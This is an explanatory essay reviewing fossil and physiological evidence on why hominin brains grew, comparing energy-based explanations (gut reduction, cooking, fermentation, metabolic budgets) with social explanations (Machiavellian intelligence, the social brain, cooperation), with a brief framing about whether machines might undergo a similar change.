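# Language, social structure and energy in the growth of human intelligence, and whether machines could undergo a similar change

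## What grew, how fast, and what counts as a cause

Hominins are the species on the human side of the split from the chimpanzee line. Only *Homo sapiens* survives. Over roughly the last two million years hominin brains more than doubled in size, and human abilities later came to far exceed those of every other animal. Researchers disagree about why. Some point to language, life in large groups, or knowledge inherited from earlier generations, any of which could have made a bigger brain more useful. Others point to energy. Brain tissue uses a lot of it, and on this view hominins grew larger brains once they could supply enough. Some people who write about artificial intelligence follow the dispute because the human case is the only known example of one kind of intelligence so far surpassing the others, and they want to know whether machines could go through something similar.

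"The growth of human intelligence" can mean three things. Brains got larger. Individuals became able to work out, remember or make more than their ancestors could. And populations became more able, so that a city can build a ship that none of its inhabitants could design and build alone. These changes happened at different times, and a good explanation of one can be a poor explanation of another.

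### Brains, individuals and populations

Only brain size leaves a direct trace in bone. Brain tissue rots, so palaeontologists measure endocranial volume, the space inside the skull. According to the 2024 review *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, this volume rose from about 450 cubic centimetres in *Australopithecus*, the genus from which *Homo* probably descended, to between 1,350 and 1,500 in Neanderthals and modern humans. Estimates of the total increase vary with the ancestor chosen as the starting point. *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) describes a tripling over four million years, while *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (2023) reports a fourfold rise over seven million years, from about 350 cubic centimetres in the earliest hominins.

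It is much harder to say how much ability an individual gained from the extra volume. *From fossils to mind* (de Sousa, Beaudet and colleagues, 2023) reports that researchers still hotly debate the link between brain size and behaviour. Measuring encephalization, the growth of the brain relative to the size expected for the body, does not settle the debate. An extinct dwarf elephant from Sicily had a brain five to seven times the expected size, a ratio that equals or exceeds those of some species of *Homo*. *Homo floresiensis*, a species about a metre tall from the Indonesian island of Flores, had an endocranial volume of around 430 cubic centimetres, no more than an australopithecine's, yet it made sophisticated tools.

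A population's ability depends on how many people there are, how they divide the work, and what they pass on to their children, so it can rise even when brains stay the same.

The timeline below compares these changes. The dates for brain growth come from *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (Gingerich, 2022), and those for *Australopithecus* and the first *Homo* come from de Sousa and colleagues. The date for stone tools is the start of the toolmaking record that *Through Time and Across Traits* (Ben-Dor and Barkai, 2026) refers to. The dates for *Homo sapiens*, farming and writing are conventional.

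| Years ago | What happened | What rose |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2 to 2 million | *Australopithecus* lives, with an endocranial volume about 20% above a chimpanzee's | Brain size, slightly |
| About 3.3 million | Earliest known stone tools | Perhaps individual ability |
| About 2.8 million | The genus *Homo* appears | Nothing clear |
| 2.0 to 1.5 million | First phase of brain growth | Brain size |
| 1.5 to 0.7 million | Brain size stays roughly level | Nothing clear |
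| 0.7 million to 10,000 | Second phase of brain growth | Brain size, probably individual ability |
| About 300,000 | *Homo sapiens* appears | As in the row above |
| About 12,000 | Farming begins | Population ability |
| About 5,000 | Writing begins | Population ability |

Stone tools give a mixed picture of individual ability. Ben-Dor and Barkai report that the amount of cutting edge toolmakers got from a given weight of stone rose greatly between the early industries and those of the Neanderthals' time, while the number of steps in making a tool stayed almost flat until about 600,000 years ago. Tools are also an imperfect guide to ability because toolmakers depend on teachers. The more recent record is clearer. Farming began at about the time brain growth ended, and writing came thousands of years later. Brains have shrunk slightly since the growth ended, so further enlargement cannot explain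 why the last 10,000 years were so productive. Evidence that shared knowledge built cities would not, however, explain why skulls began to expand two million years earlier.

### Four phases

Gingerich combined fourteen earlier studies into one series of 233 specimens from 98 dates, spanning 3.19 million years. He left out the robust, large-toothed hominins and two late small-brained species, *Homo floresiensis* and *Homo naledi*, and treated the rest as one broad lineage leading to modern humans. Because the series follows the branch that ended in large brains, it is not evidence that hominins in general were evolving larger brains.

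To distinguish a trend from a random walk, Gingerich calculated the rate of change between every pair of points in a stretch of the series and looked at how that rate varied with the time between them. Under steady growth, the rate is the same over any interval. In a random walk, each step is as likely to go up as down, and net change grows with the square root of time, so the rate falls with the square root of time. In stasis, size fluctuates around a fixed value and change doesn't accumulate, so the net rate is inversely proportional to the interval. On a logarithmic plot of rate against interval, steady growth has a slope of 0, a random walk −0.5 and stasis −1.

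After grouping the skulls into bins of 100,000 years, which is about the precision of their dates, he found four phases that differed statistically from a random walk. Brain size held level from 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago, grew until 1.5 million, held level again until 0.7 million, and grew until about 10,000 years ago. The boundaries are uncertain, because at each transition the stretches that qualify as growth overlap with those that qualify as stasis by 400,000 years or more. Finer bins also make the whole history look flatter, while coarser bins make it look more like a steady climb. But the late start of growth is fairly secure. A separate compilation of 193 fossils, *Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution and the Relationship to Cranial Capacity* (2023), also shows volumes below or barely above 500 millilitres until about two million years ago.

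Gingerich judges that the records of past environments, other animals and hominin behaviour offer no simple explanation for any of the turning points. This is a reason to be cautious about any theory that rests on one event at one date.

### Growth within species

The average brain size of a group of species can rise because existing species evolve larger brains, because a new large-brained species appears, or because a small-brained one dies out. Theories about language, society or diet nearly always concern change within a species over generations. If the average had risen mainly through extinctions, there would be little such change for those theories to explain.

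Du, Zipkin and colleagues (2018), in *Pattern and process in hominin brain size evolution are scale-dependent*, divided the fossil record into steps of 300,000 years. They split each rise in average brain size into change within surviving lineages and the effects of species turnover, with first and last appearances counted separately. Change within lineages accounted for 88% of the trend when they recognised few species and 64% when they recognised many, because dividing the fossils into more species makes more of the change count as turnover. Turnover mattered most around two million years ago, when *Homo* appeared and some australopithecines vanished.

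Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, reached a similar conclusion using 285 skulls and allowing for body mass, which Du and colleagues had set aside as too uncertain to estimate. Because nobody knows the exact hominin family tree, or the exact age and weight of most specimens, they ran each analysis 1,000 times with different plausible values. They found that brains grew relative to bodies within individual species over time. Once the model included that growth, there was no further trend from earlier species to later ones. Growth was also faster in later species, and fastest in Neanderthals. Püschel and colleagues reasonably consider this acceleration consistent with a feedback loop between brain size and sociality, culture, technology or language, but any cause that strengthened over time would also produce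 it.

*Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, however, argues that the repeated plateaus are not what one would expect if social or other processes within species had governed the trend. This objection counts more against smooth growth than against growth within species as such, because Du and colleagues also reject smooth growth. They infer bursts of selection with quiet spells between them, too brief for the fossil record to resolve.

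### In what sense the growth was fast

Gingerich fitted a straight line to the natural logarithm of endocranial volume over the whole series and got a slope of 0.416 per million years. Since e^0.416 is about 1.52, volume rose by about 52% per million years, doubling roughly every 1.7 million years. At 25 years per generation, a million years is 40,000 generations, so the increase per generation was about 0.416 / 40,000, or 0.001%. For a brain of 1,000 cubic centimetres, this is a hundredth of a cubic centimetre between parent and child. The line averages over the plateaus, so the rate in the two growth phases was somewhat higher, but of the same order of magnitude.

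That is extremely slow compared with change in wild animal populations today. The standard deviation of brain size among people is about 10%, so the average change per generation was around one ten-thousandth of a standard deviation. Gingerich estimates that the typical step from one generation to the next in the hominin series was much larger, at 0.152 standard deviations, almost exactly the median of 814 rates from modern field studies. Nearly all of those steps must have cancelled each other out. If they had all gone in the same direction, the entire rise of about 13 standard deviations would have taken fewer than 90 generations, or some 2,200 years.

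Du and colleagues calculated how fast natural selection could have enlarged the brain. They modelled proportional change over *t* generations as (1 + *e*β)^*t*, where β is the strength of selection and *e* measures how readily the trait responds to it. They set β to 0.28, a median from studies of many traits, and *e* to 0.006%, an estimate from modern human data. Constant selection at that strength would enlarge the brain by a factor of 1.2 over 300,000 years, or 11,110 generations. The growth they observed within lineages was smaller than this in every interval except the one from 1.7 to 1.4 million years ago. Ordinary selection was therefore more than strong enough to explain the growth, and no theory needs to invoke an extraordinary force.

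The growth continued in one direction for an unusually long time. Hunt (2007), in *The relative importance of directional change, random walks, and stasis*, tested which statistical model best fitted each of a set of fossil sequences of evolving traits. According to Ben-Dor and Barkai, the survey covered 251 sequences from 53 lineages, and directional change fitted best in 5% of them. More sensitive methods raise the figure to 13%. Even that may be too high, because palaeontologists like to study lineages in which they already suspect a trend. Hunt suggests that directional episodes are either rare or over too quickly to see, typically in less than 10,000 years. The hominin trend, including its plateaus, lasted about two hundred times as long.

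The comparison is loose because Hunt's sequences mostly follow single lineages, whereas the hominin series combines several species. His measure also has problems when fossils are few. Ergon (2026), in *A Critical Look at Directional Random Walk Modeling of Sparse Fossil Data*, showed by simulation and on real data that, with realistic measurement errors, the standard model of directional change can understate or overstate a trend. The 5% is only a rough indication that long trends are uncommon.

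Some evidence also casts doubt on whether there was any directional selection. Hubbe and Harvati (2026), in *Evolutionary drivers of encephalization and facial reduction in the genus Homo*, compared six evolutionary models on the skulls of 63 fossil and 24 recent members of *Homo*. For the main change in braincase shape along the *Homo sapiens* line, an undirected random walk received 96% of the statistical support and steady directional selection under 4%. For braincase size, stasis had the most support. But each line consisted of only five or six successive groups of skulls, and the scoring penalises models with more parameters. Hubbe and Harvati acknowledge that the directional model would do better on raw fit alone on the axes that show the trend. They also measured the outside of the skull, and they ask for a check against endocranial volumes. The endocranial series deserve more weight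 on whether brains grew in a sustained direction, since they measure the cavity itself and include several times as many specimens. Hubbe and Harvati's result still counts against one steady pressure throughout, an idea that Du and colleagues and Püschel and colleagues also reject.

### Higher benefit or lower cost

"What drove brain growth?" runs two questions together. Suppose a bigger brain helps an animal survive and breed, with each extra gram helping a little less than the one before, and suppose every gram costs energy to run. Selection then enlarges the brain until the benefit of a further gram equals its cost. If *B*(*m*) is the benefit of a brain of mass *m* and *C*(*m*) is its cost, brain size settles at the mass where the slopes match:

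*B*′(*m*) = *C*′(*m*)

For example, suppose a brain of size *m* has benefit *a* ln *m* and cost *cm*. Its size settles where the marginal benefit, *a*/*m*, equals the marginal cost, *c*, which is at *m* = *a*/*c*. Doubling *a* or halving *c* would each double the brain's size, so we can infer the ratio *a*/*c* from a skull alone, but not *a* or *c* separately.

A driver is a condition that raises the benefit of more brain or more learning. One example is food that an animal can reach only by skill, such as tubers deep underground. A constraint is a demand or limit that holds a trait back, such as the energy that brain tissue needs. When a constraint relaxes, the trait can grow. González-Forero puts the upkeep of brain tissue at 313 megajoules per kilogram per year, compared with 30 for the body's ordinary tissue. For a 1.3-kilogram brain, that is roughly 270 kilocalories a day, which a forager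 has to find even in bad seasons.

Neither kind of explanation works alone. Making brain tissue easier to fuel leads to larger brains only if extra tissue was already useful, and a more useful brain gets bigger only if the animal has the energy to support it. The disagreement is therefore about whether the energy limits or the usefulness of a larger brain changed, and when. Hubbe and Harvati favour the energy explanation, suggesting that meat, cooking and other cultural habits may have released hominins from energetic and other limits, and that variation could then accumulate without steady selection for larger brains.

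The timing also constrains both kinds of theory. Populations can change substantially within a few thousand years, so a single lasting change in benefit or cost would bring the brain to a new size and growth would then stop. Two million years of growth, even with plateaus, requires either a series of separate changes or one that keeps getting larger. Ben-Dor and Barkai call a single lasting change a threshold cause and one that keeps getting larger a gradient cause. They developed this distinction alongside a hypothesis about the declining size of prey, but it does not depend on that hypothesis. A habit that hominins acquired once, such as cooking, looks like a threshold cause unless its effects kept growing. A growing stock of things worth learning could be a gradient cause.

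Weighing the benefits of a larger brain against its drawbacks may be too simple a way to explain its growth. In González-Forero's simulations of hominin growth and evolution, brains reach modern human size although selection never favours brain size directly. Selection favours fertility, through more ovarian follicles late in development, and brain size rises because it is genetically correlated with follicle number. The correlation appears when individuals face hard problems in getting food and the returns from further learning do not fall steeply. The model makes strong assumptions, including clonal reproduction, and does not show that the human brain actually evolved this way. But it does show that the benefit of a larger brain may be indirect, and that a condition can cause brain growth even when a larger brain does not itself make an individual fitter.

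Learning complicates matters further, because the value of a brain depends partly on what there is to learn. Social learning is learning from other individuals or from what they have made, as when a young chimpanzee watches its mother crack nuts. Cumulative culture is knowledge and skill that build up over generations beyond what one individual could invent alone. The ordinary way of writing numbers, for example, combines place value, zero and decimal fractions, which different people contributed centuries apart and a child now learns in a few years. Social learning is common among animals and can go on for a very long time without producing cumulative culture.

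Some writers hold that human ability went through a phase change, a large shift in a system's behaviour when a smoothly changing condition passes a critical value. Water that cools steadily, for example, stays liquid down to 0 °C and then freezes. The idea describes how ability changed and is compatible with almost any cause, so an explanation also has to identify the condition that crossed the critical value. It might be brain size, food supply, or how reliably people copied one another.

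"Energy use" is ambiguous too. It can mean the energy an animal takes in as food and divides among brain, gut, muscle, growth and reproduction. It can also mean energy that people harness outside their bodies, from fire, draught animals, wind or coal. Cooking involves both, since burning wood makes more of the energy in food available to the person who eats it. The other outside sources came into use only after brain growth had ended, so they cannot have supplied the energy for it, though they may have greatly increased what populations can achieve.

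## The case that energy made the difference

Most animals would probably benefit from a better memory or sounder judgement. On the energy view, hominins and other apes could always have benefited from a larger brain, but they did not have enough spare energy to support one. On this view, hominin brains grew when hominins found more food or food that was easier to digest, or when their bodies came to use less energy elsewhere.

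This would explain why very large brains are rare, and why hominins were an exception, without supposing that early *Homo* faced harder problems than a chimpanzee does. It also fits what is known about how animals use energy. *Oxygen and the Spark of Human Brain Evolution* (Luppi, Rosas and colleagues, 2022) reports that the human brain uses 20 to 25% of the body's energy, compared with 8 to 10% in other primates and 3 to 5% in most other mammals. The anthropologists Foley and Lee wrote that whatever favours a larger brain, its demands are "satisfied only in the context of there being sufficient energy". *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* (Judaš, Sedmak and Kostović, 2013) quotes this remark with approval.

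### What a larger brain costs

González-Forero's figure for brain upkeep is 313 megajoules per kilogram per year, or about 9.9 watts per kilogram. A human brain of 1.3 kilograms therefore runs on about 13 watts, roughly the power of an LED bulb. A chimpanzee's brain weighs about 0.4 kilograms. The additional 0.9 kilograms in a human uses 0.9 × 313 = 282 megajoules a year, or about 185 kilocalories a day, which two small bananas would supply.

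That figure seems too small to have limited brain growth, but it may be an underestimate. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* ties the brain's energy use to its number of neurons instead of its mass, and Judaš and colleagues give the rate as 6 kilocalories a day per billion neurons. With 86 billion neurons in a human brain and 28 billion in a chimpanzee's, the difference is about 350 kilocalories a day.

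If energy limited brain size, it probably did so for mothers and small children in bad seasons, so an average adult day is also the wrong test. The brain stores neither glucose nor oxygen, so the body has to supply both continuously, even in a famine. The burden is heaviest in childhood. According to Judaš and colleagues, the brain uses roughly 87% of a newborn's resting energy and 44% of a five-year-old's. The mother has to supply much of this energy by eating better food, feeding for longer each day or nursing for longer.

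Fossil skulls provide some evidence that the brain's energy supply rose. The arteries that feed the brain pass through holes in the base of the skull, and the size of these holes indicates how much blood the arteries carried. de Sousa and colleagues cite a study that used this method to find a disproportionate increase in blood flow among fossil hominins. If that is right, each gram of brain may also have come to use more energy, and a calculation that assumes the same energy use per gram for ancient and modern tissue will understate the increase.

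### A smaller gut

Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed the expensive-tissue hypothesis in 1995. Humans have far larger brains than other primates of their size, yet their resting energy use per kilogram of body appeared ordinary. If the brain was using more energy but the total had not risen, some other organ had to be using less. The heart, liver, kidneys and gut also use a lot of energy, but only the gut is much smaller in humans than expected. Aiello and Wheeler concluded that energy once used for digestion had gone to the brain. Because the gut extracts energy from food, the diet had to improve before the gut could shrink and the brain could grow.

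In *Fermentation technology as a driver of human brain expansion*, Bryant, Hansen and Hecht (2023) combined Aiello and Wheeler's data with estimates of the proportions of ape guts. They compared the organs of a 65-kilogram person with those of an imaginary person of the same weight built like an ape.

| Organ | Expected from apes (kg) | Actual (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Brain | 0.45 | 1.30 |
| Colon | 0.85 | 0.22 |
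| Small intestine | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Rest of the gut | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| Liver | 1.56 | 1.40 |
| Heart | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Kidneys | 0.24 | 0.30 |

The human gut is about 0.78 kilograms lighter than expected, and the brain is 0.85 kilograms heavier. Gut and brain tissue both use about 313 megajoules per kilogram a year, so the smaller gut saves about 160 kilocalories a day, while the additional brain tissue uses about 175. These figures are close, but the expected masses are rough midpoints and the match could be a coincidence.

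Meat is the leading candidate for the better food. Early *Homo* left butchered bones, but some researchers think regular hunting began much later. Scavengers who arrive after the carnivores have finished find little meat, though some argue that groups of hominins drove carnivores off fresh kills. Tubers are another candidate, though perhaps a weaker one than they once seemed. An influential estimate of their calories counted the whole tuber, but the Hadza, foragers in Tanzania, throw away the fibrous parts. Bryant and colleagues report that wild tubers may contain as little as a quarter of the calories originally claimed.

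If brains and guts compete for energy in mammals generally, species with larger brains should have smaller guts. Navarrete and colleagues tested this in 2011 in 100 mammal species, including 23 primates. As *Physical Activity Protects the Human Brain against Metabolic Stress* describes, they controlled for fat-free body mass and found that neither the digestive tract nor any other energy-intensive organ was smaller in species with larger brains. This is strong evidence against a general rule. A trade-off could still have happened once, in hominins, but the case for it would then rest on a single lineage.

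Mammals with larger brains did have less body fat. An animal can survive a lean season by storing fat or by being good at finding food, and perhaps most species specialise in one or the other. Humans don't fit this pattern well either, since they have large brains and more body fat than other apes.

A trade-off between brain and gut is at least possible in some animals. When researchers bred guppies for larger brains relative to their bodies, the fish also evolved smaller guts. The evidence in humans is thin. Bezerra, Helle and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the expensive-tissue hypothesis’ prediction of inter-tissue competition using causal modelling*, scanned 70 healthy women of South Asian ancestry, most of them in their twenties, and measured their brains, hearts, livers, kidneys, spleens, limb muscle and fat. Their statistical model inferred investment in the brain from several brain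 measurements and used other variables to guard against reversed cause and effect. Greater investment in the brain went with less lean tissue (an estimate of −0.41, with a 95% interval from −1.13 to 0.23) and less fat (−0.56, from −2.46 to 2.28). Both intervals include zero, so the study is compatible with a trade-off, with none, or with the opposite. It also left out the gut, which moves too much to scan clearly. Even a firm result would have been hard to interpret, because differences among living women could reflect childhood nutrition and have little to do with how hominins evolved.

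### Cooking and the hours in a day

The primatologist Richard Wrangham argues that cooking was the decisive improvement in diet. Heat softens food, so people spend less time chewing it. It also alters starch and protein so that digestive enzymes can break down more of them and the body spends less energy on digestion. People who cook therefore get more usable energy from the same root or piece of meat, and can manage with smaller teeth and a smaller gut. Molars did shrink during hominin evolution.

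Karina Fonseca-Azevedo and Suzana Herculano-Houzel asked whether hominins could have fed a human brain without cooking. They estimated how much energy a primate gathers in an hour of feeding and compared it with what the body and brain need in a day. The calculation has roughly this form:

*H* = (70*M*^0.75 + 6*N*) / (*kM*^0.526)

*H* is the hours of feeding needed per day, *M* is body mass in kilograms, *N* is the number of neurons in billions and *k* is a constant fitted to living primates. The first term in the numerator is the usual formula for resting energy use, in kilocalories per day, and the second is the energy the neurons use. Large animals must feed for longer because the body's energy needs rise faster with size than the energy gathered per hour. If we ignore the brain, doubling body mass increases daily feeding time by about 17%, since 2^(0.75 − 0.526) is about 1.17.

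Having more neurons lengthens feeding time further. A 60-kilogram ape with 30 billion neurons would need about 1,690 kilocalories a day at rest, and the same ape with a human's 86 billion would need about 2,025, or 20% more. If the first could feed itself in seven and a half hours, the second would need nine. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel themselves estimated that a modern human living on an ape's raw diet would need more than nine hours a day to feed. They judged this impracticable and proposed that cooking had removed the limit.

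*Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking* objects that the estimate of energy gathered per hour comes from ten primate species that live mostly on plants, so it leaves out any shift towards meat and fat. The paper's alternative model multiplies hours of foraging by an average hourly yield that does not depend on body size. To get 2,025 kilocalories in six hours, a forager needs about 340 an hour, whether from cooked roots, raw marrow or anything else. The objection is a good one, because the original calculation shows that a hominin with a human brain could not have lived as other apes do, but it doesn't show that cooking made the difference.

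The dates cause more trouble for the cooking hypothesis. Bryant and colleagues give 1.5 million years ago as the age often cited for the earliest evidence of fire use, by *Homo erectus*. In Gingerich's series, brains had by then been growing for half a million years and would soon stop. Older fires may have left no trace, so hominins could have been cooking before growth began. But the plateau that followed is also hard to explain. On the energy view, getting more energy from food should have led to growth within thousands of years, yet brain size stayed roughly level for another 800,000. Early hominins may have used fire only now and then and not cooked regularly until about 700,000 years ago, when the second phase of growth began. In that case, cooking could have caused the later growth, but something else would have to explain the earlier growth.

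### Fermentation before fire

Bryant and colleagues also doubt the cooking explanation because making and keeping a fire takes planning, which would have been hard for an animal whose brain was barely larger than an ape's. They suggest that fermentation came first. Bacteria in the colon already ferment fibre that the body's enzymes cannot digest, producing short-chain fatty acids that the body uses as fuel. Bacteria and yeasts in the surroundings can do much the same to stored food. They break starch and protein into smaller molecules, add B vitamins and destroy compounds that stop the body absorbing minerals. They can also make some poisonous food safe. In bitter cassava, fermentation helps remove up to 95% of the toxin that would otherwise release cyanide. A hominin could have benefited just by keeping food somewhere and coming back to eat it, without understanding any of this, and others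 could have picked up the habit.

The colon has less to do if food arrives partly digested. It shrank by 74%, more than any other organ in the table above, while the small intestine grew. Short-chain fatty acids from the gut supply only 2 to 10% of a person's energy, compared with 30% in howler monkeys and an estimated 57% in gorillas.

These facts are good evidence that humans depend much less than gorillas on fermenting fibre in the gut. They are weaker evidence that fermented food was the reason, because eating meat and marrow, or cooked roots, would also have reduced the fibre reaching the colon. They also describe living people, so they don't show when the change happened. Bryant and colleagues surveyed fermentation around the world to show that it works in many environments, but that isn't evidence that hominins fermented food two million years ago. The fermentation hypothesis does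 have one advantage over the cooking hypothesis in that it requires less of the first hominins to benefit.

### A larger budget, or a different division of it

Aiello and Wheeler assumed that humans use no more energy than expected for their size, which now looks doubtful. Researchers can measure total daily energy use by giving people and apes water labelled with rare isotopes of hydrogen and oxygen. The hydrogen leaves the body in water, while the oxygen leaves in both water and carbon dioxide, so the difference between the two rates of loss shows how much carbon dioxide the animal breathed out and hence how much fuel it burned. Pontzer and colleagues used this method in 2016 and found that, after allowing for body size and activity, humans use about 400 kilocalories a day more than chimpanzees and bonobos, 635 more than gorillas and 820 more than orangutans. *The Homo erectus Female Revisited*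 calls the results a surprise, because older estimates based on resting metabolism and activity had missed such differences between species.

An additional 400 kilocalories would cover the larger brain on either estimate of how much energy it uses. On the lower estimate, about half would be left over for other things, such as having children more often. Much of the difference is in resting metabolism, which may have seemed unremarkable because of the choice of comparison. Primates use about half as much energy as other placental mammals of similar weight, according to *The energy allocation trade-offs underlying life history traits in hypometabolic strepsirhines*, so a rate that is high for an ape can look normal or low for a mammal. More recent work, in *The aorta in humans and African great apes*, addresses the same question by looking at the heart, which has to pump more blood to sustain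 a higher rate of energy use.

A faster metabolism requires more food, though. Pontzer's measurements reduce the need to assume that a smaller gut freed energy for the brain, but they don't show where the extra 400 kilocalories came from or when hominins began to need them.

Karin Isler and Carel van Schaik combine both possibilities in their expensive brain hypothesis. A species can fuel a larger brain by taking in more energy overall, or by using less for something else, such as digestion, movement, growth or reproduction. Humans seem to have done some of each. Children's bodies grow slowly during the years when their brains need the most fuel, and Judaš and colleagues report a suggestion that selection slowed this growth partly because this kept the brain supplied. Humans don't save energy on reproduction in the same way. Women in foraging societies usually have children at shorter intervals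 than other great apes do, even though each child needs more energy. This is possible because other members of the group help to feed the children, so part of the energy supply depends on how people live together.

An experiment in *Brain size, gut size and cognitive abilities* (Goncerzewicz, Górkiewicz and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a larger energy budget leads to a larger brain in mice. It compared mice bred over generations for high resting metabolic rate, low resting metabolic rate or high peak metabolic rate with mice bred at random. The mice with a high resting rate had larger guts, livers, hearts and kidneys, but their brains did not differ significantly in size from those of the other mice. They did, however, learn faster. When one of two bottles in their cage contained sugar water, they increased their visits to it more quickly than the other mice, and when a bottle contained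 bitter quinine, only they significantly cut their visits. In slices of their hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory, connections between neurons also strengthened more after stimulation.

All the mice ate the same food, so the experiment could not test what happens when a better diet allows the gut to shrink. No one had bred the mice for tasks at which a larger brain would help, either. Still, a larger energy budget did not by itself enlarge the brain in these mice. If metabolism can improve learning without changing brain size, more energy could have made some hominins cleverer without changing their skulls.

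### Energy from outside the body

Human energy use has multiplied since human brain size stopped increasing. The American anthropologist Leslie White argued in 1943, in *Energy and the Evolution of Culture*, that culture advances as people harness more energy per head each year, or as their tools use it more efficiently. He later summed this up as *E* × *T* → *C*, with *E* for energy per head, *T* for the efficiency of technology and *C* for the level of culture. Foragers had few sources of energy besides their own muscles and fire. Farmers could capture more sunlight through crops and animals, and industrial societies added the sunlight stored in coal and oil. White held that each increase in energy made a more complex society possible.

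In *The Measure of Civilization* (2013), the historian Ian Morris estimated the increase. He counted all the energy people capture, including food, fuel and raw materials, in the most developed societies of the West at each date. His estimates rise from about 4,000 kilocalories per person per day near the end of the last ice age to 31,000 in the Roman Empire at its height, 38,000 in 1800 and 230,000 in 2000. He reconstructed the ancient figures from patchy evidence, but the overall rise is so large that errors in them matter little. The figure for 2000 is about 11 kilowatts per person, more than 800 times what a brain uses.

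It is less clear that the energy caused the growth in ability. Coal lay under Britain throughout human history, but people could not use it until they learned to mine and burn it, and much later to drive engines with it. In this case, captured energy was a result of collective ability. Once people had the coal, though, it also increased what they could learn and do. Early steam engines pumped water out of coal mines, which yielded more coal to run engines and to make iron for better ones. Farming had worked in a similar way thousands of years earlier, since its surplus fed smiths, scribes and others who did not grow food.

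White's formula has trouble separating the two directions of influence because *T* includes much of what the formula is supposed to explain. In several rich countries, energy use per head has been flat or falling since the 1970s, while science and technology have continued to advance. A follower of White can attribute this to greater efficiency (a higher *T*), which is largely a matter of people knowing how to do more with the same energy. Morris avoids the problem by using energy capture mainly as a measure of social development. But his index cannot show that energy drives development, because energy capture is one of the four things the index adds up.

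### When a relaxed constraint is a cause

Removing a limit on brain size can count as a cause of growth only if a larger brain was already worth having. The strongest form of the energy view therefore depends on hominins always having had a use for a larger brain. There is reason to doubt that animals generally have such a use, because a rich diet allows a larger brain but in most lineages has not been enough to produce one. Cats, for example, have eaten meat for millions of years and have short guts, but their brains are about average for mammals of their size.

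The energy supply would also have to change for some reason other than hominins becoming cleverer. A change of climate that made rich food easier to find would qualify. Butchery, cooking and fermentation are harder to classify, because hominins learned to do them, and a better brain may have helped them to learn. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025), in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, raise this problem for any argument from correlation. Large brains may go with a particular way of life because that way of life favoured them, or because brains that had grown for other reasons made it possible. If skill brought in the food that fed the brain, the additional energy was a benefit of having a better brain as well as a means of sustaining it.

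Hominin brains may have grown larger without any fall in the energy used per gram of brain. In *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, González-Forero and Gardner (2018) used a model to match the adult brain and body sizes of six *Homo* species. They kept the energy used per gram of each tissue constant and varied the challenges of getting food and how much additional learning improved success at them. This is only a model, but it shows that hominins could have obtained the energy for larger brains through the skills those brains let them learn.

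The evidence so far strongly supports energy as an explanation for why brains did not grow sooner or larger, but gives weaker support to energy as an explanation for why they grew in hominins in particular. Any theory of brain growth has to explain where at least 185 kilocalories a day came from, including for mothers and children in bad seasons. Most of the proposed explanations depend on skills that one generation of hominins could learn from another, or on food sharing.

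## The case that social life made the difference

A richer diet could have fuelled a larger brain, but the brain also had to be useful. On the social view, it helped hominins deal with one another. Members of a group compete for food and mates, take sides in quarrels and choose partners, and an individual who does these things well leaves more descendants.

Rivals and allies become harder to predict as they become cleverer, whereas fruit doesn't become harder to find when the monkeys looking for it do. If everyone in a group gets better at bargaining or deceit, an individual has to improve just to keep its place, so larger brains in one generation can increase the benefit of larger brains in the next. This would make social life a gradient cause, one that could go on favouring larger brains for as long as hominins could feed them.

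### Outwitting rivals

The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey argued in 1976 that apes seem cleverer than their practical lives require, and that their hardest problems come from dealing with other apes. Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten developed this into the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis, according to which selection favoured animals that could manipulate others and detect deception. In one case they described, a young baboon came upon an adult that had just dug up some food. The youngster screamed as if under attack, its mother chased the adult away, and the youngster ate the food.

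If the baboon planned this, it had to work out what its mother could see, what she would conclude from the scream and what she would do next. The mental demands would keep rising, because as deceivers improved, selection would favour better detectors of deceit, and vice versa. But the baboon may only have learned that screaming near an adult with food tends to get it the food, which is much simpler.

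Dunbar and Shultz (2017), in *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?*, report that deception is more frequent in primates with a relatively larger neocortex, the layered outer part of the brain. They still reject Machiavellian behaviour as the main cause, because it gives animals a reason to leave a group and none to join one. They add that antelope and similar animals gather on rich pasture with plenty of companions to exploit, yet have not evolved such deception or larger brains. But if predators already force animals to live together, rivalry within the group can still favour larger brains. Grass is also hard to steal, so grazing herds may not be a fair test.

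### Holding a group together

Robin Dunbar, an Oxford psychologist, proposed the social brain hypothesis in the 1990s. He argued that primates live in groups mainly for protection against predators and need large brains to keep those groups together.

Dunbar and Shultz describe the demands of living in a group. Animals that want to stay together have to feed, rest and move at the same times, so some must leave a meal before they have finished. Crowding causes quarrels, and even mild harassment can disrupt a female's hormones and lower her fertility. Monkeys and apes protect themselves by grooming a few allies, who support them in disputes. Before pushing a weaker neighbour off its food, a monkey therefore has to remember who the neighbour's allies are, including any out of sight, and hold back if necessary. The number of relationships that might matter rises faster than the size of the group.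 A group of *n* animals contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so five animals form 10 pairs and fifty form 1,225.

On this hypothesis, the demand rises when animals move into more dangerous places, where they need larger groups. Relationships seem to affect reproduction, since female baboons with more social partners live longer and have more offspring. But the demand levels off once groups stop growing, unlike in a contest between deceivers. Grooming also limits group size, because it takes time from feeding and digestion. Dunbar and Shultz cite modelling in which leaf-eating colobus monkeys could live in groups as large as those of the related red colobus only if they ate more fruit.

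### Cooperating on shared goals

Henrike Moll and Michael Tomasello accepted that competition explains the intelligence of other primates, but argued in 2007 that humans also needed what they called Vygotskian intelligence. They named it after the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who studied how children learn through collaboration and teaching. It depends on shared intentionality, the ability to pursue a goal as something "we" are doing. For example, two people carrying a table downstairs each keep track of the common goal, their own part, the other person's part, and the fact that they both know all this.

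In 2006, Felix Warneken, Frances Chen and Tomasello tested for this ability by having an adult stop in the middle of a joint activity. Children of 18 and 24 months tried to get the adult to start again, but three young chimpanzees never did.

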